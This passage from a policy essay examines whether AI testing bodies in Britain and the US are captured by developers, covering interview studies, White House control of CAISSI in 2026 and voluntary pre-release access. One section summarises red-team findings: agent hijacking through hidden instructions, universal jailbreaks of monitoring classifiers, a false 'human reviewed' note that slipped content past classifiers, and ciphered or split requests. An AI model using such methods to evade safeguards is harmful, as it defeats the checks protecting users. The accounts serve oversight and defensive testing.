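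Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because companies and investors have made them when doing so helped their own case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites the danger of capture as a reason not to have a central government regulator at all. The 2025 paper adds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies and other established groups, whose interests a regulator would also have to face.

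### Evidence about AI policy in general

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Like Carpenter and Moss, they count industry influence as capture only where it has led to a policy against the public interest. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies might exert influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

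| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, often at private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and steer university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for wealth, fame or technical skill | 7 |
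| Media capture | Pay for content and host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Ideas rank high in this list, well above money. This matters for testing bodies, which award no contracts but do choose which dangers to measure. One expert described companies hosting workshops where they helped officials decide what the main risks of AI were. A tester who accepted a company's view of the main risks might test those rigorously and leave out others.

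Still, most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying so. None saw companies trying to shape the structure of the institutions that would govern AI. But an expert at a think tank predicted that, once regulation arrived, the revolving door could reach "a scale that we see in the defense sector". Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible specialists were outside the industry.

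The interviews also took place too early to provide much evidence about government testers, because AISI was about three months old and had hardly any record to judge. The experts' most relevant comments were about private auditors and model evaluators. One expert suspected some indirect influence because auditors and companies speak at the same events. The researchers did not choose the seventeen experts at random, so the interviews cannot establish how often such influence works, even if the experts are well placed to notice it.

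In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team narrowed more than 24,000 search results to 181 relevant reports and sampled the 75 from those.

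Two people coded each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were the most common category, followed by breaches or strained readings of existing law, for example on copyright and privacy. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify the companies' position. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", with complaints about red tape close behind, followed by appeals to the national interest.

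Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure how much capture there is. The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked set and 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The list is also much wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes breaking copyright law, for example, which does not in itself turn a public body away from the public interest. An article can also report an attempt at influence that failed.

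The study gives some support to the triangle's claim about politicians. In eight articles, the coders found both a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue and an appeal to competitiveness. Politicians who want national success in AI would likely talk this way, though they may have held the view before any company put it to them. The study did not examine testing bodies separately, so it cannot show whether such arguments affect what testers do.

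### Capture without a bargain

Adams's officials were sincere, but they also received something in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the American law professor James Kwak describes how an industry might get its way even if officials received nothing. He wanted to explain why US financial regulators had so often sided with the banks in the years before the crisis of 2007 and 2008. In one case from the 1990s, a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which exempted Citibank from California's law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

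Kwak treats the regulator's view as plausible. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of rules could have made credit cheaper. OpenAI appeals to a similar idea when it asks for a single national law on AI safety. Kwak asks why officials who faced several plausible views of the public interest kept choosing the one that suited the banks.

Kwak argues that regulators are captured partly because people tend to adopt the views of those they regard as members of their own group, those with higher status and those they know socially. Psychologists and economists have produced the first two effects in the laboratory. Participants gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary. In another experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and others offered them more money in a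 bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. One of the bank's existing regulators said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the regulator for a visitor.

Kwak calls this cultural capture. It works through unstated, shared assumptions and can give the industry the same result as a bargain. It does not always meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to act with intent. A company could meet that requirement by deliberately cultivating officials, but officials may also absorb its outlook just by working alongside its staff.

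AI testing seems to offer the right conditions for this kind of capture. A tester who trained with a developer's researchers, admires their work and expects to see them at the next conference would be subject to all three influences. Tours of duty like those OpenAI proposes would strengthen these influences. But Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. A testing body that attracts people who worry about dangerous AI may be more like the environmental agency.

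The interviews by Wei and colleagues only partly support this. Experts in seven interviews mentioned status, and one spoke of politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with the banks.

Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the difficult part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". When critics asked for proof that it happens, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepted the criticism, because any regulatory decision has several possible explanations. He still thinks ignoring cultural capture would be a mistake, since rules against bribery do nothing about this kind of influence.

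## The arguments that this is not capture by developers

Kwak admits that any regulatory decision has several possible explanations, and the same is true of decisions by testing bodies. Defenders of these bodies say that testers have to work closely with developers to find serious flaws. A separate argument applies only to the American body, CAISSI, where White House officials rather than developers decided in 2026 who would lead it and what it could publish.

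### Joint security work in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described months of security work with AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, and the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the company's constitutional classifiers, which defend against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

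Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff learn how the system fitted together. After the release, they found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material that an agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

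AISI's work on the biological safeguards took longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests.

Both companies gave the testers far more access than customers get. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some defences so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on known weaknesses, and its classifiers' scores.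 With this access, testers could build an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each layer of defence.

The companies listed these flaws and remedies:

| System | Testing body | What the testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISSI | Two flaws that, with agent hijacking, let an attacker take over a session | Repaired them within one business day |
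| OpenAI's biological safeguards | AISI | More than a dozen weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system and ways to move harmful content past it | Changed the product, the enforcement of its policies and the training of its classifiers |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | A false note that a human had reviewed the content got it past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
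| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them | Restructured the whole safeguard system |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | Harmful requests in cipher, or split into harmless-looking pieces | Improved detection and filtering |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Both | An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

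OpenAI wrote that it had assessed all the reports and that some had led to each kind of change. The CEPA article went further and said that the company had fixed every weakness before it released GPT-5, which OpenAI did not say.

According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the joint work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Anthropic argued that outsiders who work with a company for a long time learn its systems well enough to find complex flaws that a single test would miss. Its own example of the encoded jailbreak supports this, since that flaw led the company to rebuild its defences, which is much more work than blocking one trick. Testers who only wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic could have stopped at the easy flaws.

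### Where tester and developer want the same thing

The developers wanted to find these flaws. A jailbreak that criminals discover first can do a company serious harm, but if a government tester reports it privately, the company can fix it and cite the episode as evidence of responsible conduct. Testers and developers therefore had the same interest, and their agreement does not show what a tester would do if their interests conflicted, for example if the tester concluded that a launch should wait or wanted to publish a finding that would drive away the developer's customers.

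The companies also chose what to describe, and nearly every weakness they described in detail already had a remedy. Readers could not tell how many findings the companies had left out. Even AISI's judgement that the work had made OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger appeared in OpenAI's article.

*CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said that President Trump had told the centre to work with leading American developers to "protect the private sector from AI security risks". AISI had mentioned governments' need to understand the risks before it mentioned the developers. A follower of Adams could call the American version a service from an agency to its industry, since the developers received skilled testing from public employees.

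But the public also benefited, because an attacker who hijacked ChatGPT Agent would have taken over the accounts of ordinary users. Finding such a flaw is consistent with the public interest, so frequent meetings, shared documents and joint announcements are poor evidence of capture. Better evidence would be how a testing body handles a finding that the developer cannot quickly fix and would prefer to keep quiet.

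Close cooperation and public reporting once went together in the United States. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gave the results of tests that the American and British bodies ran jointly before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. A longer technical report for specialists accompanied it. CAISSI's model reports stopped in June 2026, and the argument about executive control depends largely on who stopped them.

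### A director for four days

The White House had intervened at CAISSI before then. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose as the centre's director Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Burns started on a Monday and was no longer director by that Thursday.

Accounts differ on who decided to remove Burns. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Washington Post's sources, as relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), blamed the White House and said officials there were concerned that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions,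 and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal only partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

The director's dismissal counts against the claim that developers controlled CAISI. A captured agency would be expected to hire its director from the industry, but the White House apparently reversed such an appointment because of the industry connection. However, officials were in a dispute with the director's former employer in particular, so little can be inferred from the dismissal about how much influence rival companies had.

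The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Within two weeks the centre had its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan, Axios reported. Later in May, the department removed the website section describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

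### The June order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. It required the treasury secretary and the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

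The order gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for these models. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others. The order ruled out requiring a licence or permission to release a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both set the standards and decide which models met them, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also criticised the lack of published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who would receive models early.

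On 9 June, a week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal revealed that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new order into effect. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISSI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. The Journal's reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article in detail.

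The Journal's account of official thinking linked the instruction to growing fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, gave no public reason for the halt and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The centre had still not resumed publication when ABC News carried the Associated Press investigation in November. This supports the Journal's account of the halt but does not confirm that national security was the motive.

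The security concern is plausible, because a detailed report on how a model helps attackers could be useful to them, and AISI withholds some results for that reason. Yet AISI quickly published findings on Mythos, so a government can evidently publish its conclusions while withholding dangerous details. Officials in Washington may have believed that attackers could learn which model to try from even a general conclusion, but if so, they did not explain this publicly.

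Another possible motive is rivalry between government offices. According to the Journal's sources, the order was a victory for Cairncross and for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. An office taking over a task has a reason to quiet the office that did it before, regardless of what developers want.

Members of Congress noticed the halt quickly. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the Journal's article in a letter asking Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre for exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company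 DeepSeek. The centre had published its latest DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May.

### Decisions without the testers

Around the time of the Journal's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models went off the market until it had worked with the government to strengthen their security. This severe measure against a leading developer came from the department that houses CAISSI.

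Transformer reported that CAISSI had apparently tested the model days earlier and that Fall had received a briefing on its abilities, but that the tests seemed to have had little effect on the decision. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISSI also played only a minor part when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

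Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described similar competition among officials. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. So even the officials who had gained from the June order were not united.

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. His departure is therefore not evidence for either side, although a director who had seen others make the main decisions might well have wanted to leave.

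Developers have less reason to capture a testing body whose findings the government ignores. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. CAISI's own reports were on hold, so readers could not learn about its work from the government or from these documents.

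### A framework that only companies could read

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

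Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show the framework only to participating companies. The executive order classified the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Asked about this, an official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

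The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit and allegations that the secrecy might conceal corruption or manipulation of AI models. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Cairncross's office later declined to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

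### Closer to the president

The October plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House would have placed them under Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, the White House began helping to run CAISSI around the time of Burns's dismissal, with the department's consent.

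In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials told it that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some people argued that the change, by bringing the centre closer to the president, could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It was short of both. Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, and the centre's tests had little influence in June.

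Britain offers some support for this view. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than its American counterpart. Its judgements were still reaching the public in November, four months after it moved to the centre of government. A testing body can therefore be close to a head of government and still report openly. The American case differs because, four months before the plan to move the testers became public, officials had told them to stop publishing.

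The critics in the November report feared instead that the administration might politicise the centre's work, and that someone might alter or mute its findings out of deference to the technology industry.

### Who gained from the silence

People who suspect capture can accept almost all of this history and still argue that developers benefited from the halt, whoever ordered it. The halt removed the part of the arrangement that developers controlled least. CAISSI went on testing, so developers could presumably still learn about flaws in their own products, but customers, investors and most legislators could no longer read what the government had found.

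But developers whose models had performed well lost independent reports that they could show to buyers. American companies also lost the centre's public criticism of DeepSeek, which Budd valued because it steered businesses away from a Chinese competitor. And OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before the Journal's article. A company could want a well-funded tester and still prefer that it not publish its findings, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI wanted this.

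In any case, a benefit is not a cause, and the halt would count as capture only if developers had helped to bring it about. Several reports show that companies had the opportunity to lobby for it:

- In late April Cairncross's office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). They discussed the security concerns that models such as Mythos had raised.
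- An earlier draft of the June order reportedly allowed the government 90 days with a model before release. The final version allowed up to 30, which suits a developer in a hurry.
- Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent during the June dispute.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the August meeting on the framework.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) listed the administration's openness to outside interests among the reasons to doubt its oversight of AI. The four items justify some suspicion, but none of the reports describes a developer asking officials to stop CAISSI's publications or explains who wanted the shorter review period. Developers are obvious candidates, but so are officials who worried about slowing American companies competing with China.

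The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the industry's allies in the White House arranged the halt. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two advisers most closely associated with Silicon Valley, had led much of the administration's AI policy. By June, Sacks was no longer involved day to day and Krishnan was about to leave. Their ally Ryan Baasch remained at the National Economic Council, and Transformer reported that he kept pressing for policies friendlier to industry. But the known participant in the halt was Cairncross, whose office stood to gain from the new arrangements. On present evidence, rivalry within the government and concern about security explain the halt at least as well as lobbying does.

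The framework gives more reason for suspicion, because developers helped shape the rules under which the government would test them. The government had good reason to consult them, since the scheme was voluntary and it needed to know what they would agree to, and they had to see the final terms. This doesn't explain why legislators and independent researchers could not see the terms too. Their exclusion closely resembles the seventh condition for an iron triangle, under which outsiders lack the information they need to interfere. Companies that were not invited also had to guess at the terms, which could favour the largest developers, although the White House said it was talking to "many more" than the three that had commented on the draft. The unpublished terms might be generous to developers or quite strict.

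The events of 2026 fit the rest of the triangle less well. If developers as a group controlled the White House, they would hardly have let it take Anthropic's best models off the market. Amazon's approach to Bessent suggests that companies try to use the government's power against one another. Legislators were not united either, since a senator from the president's party objected to the halt within three weeks of learning about it. Executive control describes the American body better than an iron triangle does, though this does not settle how much any one company influenced the officials in charge.

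Internal records might show why CAISI stopped publishing. Messages between developers and Cairncross's office from April to early June would be the most useful, because his office met the companies before he helped order the halt. However, Protect Democracy's lawsuit sought documents about the framework, so even a complete victory might not reveal the reason.

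## Whether reliance on voluntary access changes what testers report

AISI went on publishing after officials told its American counterpart to stop, so its reports are the better place to look for signs that testers go easy on developers. AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. A developer that dislikes one of its reports can send the next model late, leave out useful information or send nothing, though it cannot cut the institute's budget or dismiss its director.

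### What developers can give or withhold

Access ranges from the use that any customer gets to months of work alongside a developer's engineers.

| Kind of access | What testers can do with it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send prompts to the released product | The developer, which can ban accounts |
| Versions without some safeguards | Measure what the model can do when nothing stops it, and attack each defence separately | The developer |
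| Internal documents and data | Notice blind spots in their own tests and check the company's safety claims | The developer |
| Time before release | Design tests for the particular model and report flaws before the public can use it | The developer and, in 2026, also the White House |

Testers learn the least from ordinary use of a model. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they learn that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model could explain it without them. Developers therefore sometimes supply "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* lists such versions among the material OpenAI gave AISI in 2025.

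Some outside reviewers have had no access before release, some less than a week and others more than 20 working days. In a few days, testers can do little more than run the tests they already have. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a review after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch.

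Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as training details that could help a competitor copy a model or an attacker defeat it. But choosing what to share also lets them favour convenient research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, partly through interviews with researchers. It concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can give priority to work that is "less commercially threatening". The study was about outside researchers in general, but if developers treated government testers the same way, they could influence the published results by choosing which questions the testers could answer, even if nobody changed a word of a report.

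The American body signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026, when it announced three more agreements, it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

The terms on publication matter as much as the terms on access. Developers already see many findings before the public does, because testers report flaws to them so they can fix them, and this need not compromise the testers. A right to delay a report or demand changes would be more serious, because a developer could then bargain over the wording without threatening to withhold a model. Developers' early access to findings does not show that any of them has such a right. The Commerce Department made its newest agreements harder to check when it removed their description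 from its website in May 2026.

### Late and refused access

Developers were slow to cooperate. In spring 2024, about six months after AISI opened, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first letting the institute test them. Anthropic had not yet allowed such tests either. Its co-founder Jack Clark called them "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

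That year the leading developers made public commitments on safety testing and transparency. The MLex commentary *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that by September 2025 campaigners feared Google DeepMind was breaking its commitments through a new way of releasing models. It also described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies, and attributed all of this to attempts to avoid strict rules. Critics could thus object both to Google DeepMind's distance from the testers and to the other two companies' closeness to them. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that all three companies were giving AISI their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

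Two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model for testing but had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that some people in Britain feared Washington alone would come to review the most advanced models.

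The timing looked bad because AISI had published an embarrassing report on the previous version, Mythos 5, only weeks earlier. Anthropic may have been punishing the institute, which is what critics of voluntary access fear, but there were at least two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic was being cautious. After AISI's report, it acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations, and tightened its containment and monitoring.

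The other is pressure from the White House. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross's office, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. One official told Politico that this was the policy "with every new frontier model", because the companies were American. The models affected seem to have included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed that these models were affected when Kelly (2026) asked them for *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

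The White House explanation fits most of the facts. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad. OpenAI, which had done much better in AISI's report, received the same request. In October the administration withdrew its objection, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report.

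Some facts fit less well with the White House request as the explanation for Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI was able to test it. AISI had also just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later coverage dated the White House request to September, but Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the request may have come too late to explain the decision. Apart from the timing, though, nothing in the published accounts suggests retaliation.

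The American government therefore has some control over what a British tester can examine. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Telegraph credited Narayan with lobbying for the change of policy in October. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. The minister told Bloomberg that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

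### When it pays to stay silent

Even a small risk of losing access could affect what a tester publishes. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why.

Suppose a tester has a damaging finding about a developer's model. Let b be the benefit of publishing it, including the tester's reputation for honesty. Let V be the value of future access to that developer's models, and p the added chance of losing that access because of the publication. The expected cost of publishing is p × V, so the tester publishes if

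b > p × V

If publishing a finding is worth b = 10 to the tester and keeping access is worth V = 100, the tester publishes only if p, the added chance of losing access, is below 0.1. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 and the tester publishes, but at 20% it is 20 and the tester withholds the finding.

The word "added" matters because AISI would have gained nothing by staying silent if the White House would have kept the next model from it whatever it wrote. An unreliable supply of models lowers V and makes publishing more attractive. p rises only if a company or a government would punish the report itself, or if the tester believes it would. AISI may have found it as hard as anyone else to tell why Mythos 5.1 did not arrive, and testers who suspect a punishment may become more careful even if there was none.

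p may be lower if a developer fears being seen to refuse access. In the summer of 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, and a company that shut AISI out after a critical report would have strengthened the case for one. If that fear reduced p from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected loss in the example would fall from 20 to 5, and the tester would publish. This fear has less effect when a company can plausibly blame the refusal on someone else, such as the US government. p can also be lower because testers find flaws that developers want to fix.

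A legal right of access would bring p close to zero for whatever the law covered, but it might not cover everything of value, such as weekly calls with the developer's engineers. Suppose the law secures 70 of the 100 units of access and the other 30 still depend on the developer's goodwill. If the chance of losing those 30 is 20%, the expected loss is only 6 units, so the tester publishes. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 15 units and the tester again stays silent.

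Testers can also soften a report instead of suppressing it. Suppose access is worth 100 to a tester, and publishing a finding in full has a benefit of 10 but adds an 8% chance of losing access, for a net gain of 2. A milder version has a benefit of only 6 but adds a 2% chance, for a net gain of 4. The tester would rather publish the full version than nothing but would gain more from the milder one, so outsiders would see a steady flow of reports that look honest.

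The most alarming findings are the least likely to be withheld. With b = 50, the tester would publish unless p reached 0.5. The withheld findings would be moderately serious ones, such as a safeguard that fails more often than the company has admitted. A testing body could therefore publish several dramatic reports while still withholding other findings.

The calculation treats honesty as one benefit among others, but many civil servants would regard it as a duty and publish regardless. A testing body also has rules and superiors, not just incentives. The most direct evidence on whether incentives matter in practice comes from pollution control.

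### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its wastewater and smoke. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently leaving out many of the measurements.

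The researchers and the state regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
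- In the second year an auditor's pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The legal limit for fine particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and most of their readings fell just below it. Independent checks found that 59% of readings were over the limit.

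| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the independent readings did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, or if regulators had set the limit to suit the plants. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors had made up figures low enough to pass without attracting attention.

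Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to get more reliable reports.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. But all four changes took effect together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' choice of auditor. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

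AISI differs from a Gujarat auditor in ways that should make it more honest. Taxpayers fund it, and it does carry out its tests. Its staff would lose standing with other researchers if someone caught them inventing results. A developer cannot easily replace AISI with a more lenient government tester, although it could give more access to one body than to another.

AISI's position is weaker in one respect, because a developer can lawfully release a model in Britain that AISI has never seen. The law required Gujarat plants to submit an audit, and those that didn't risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, though some went unpunished.

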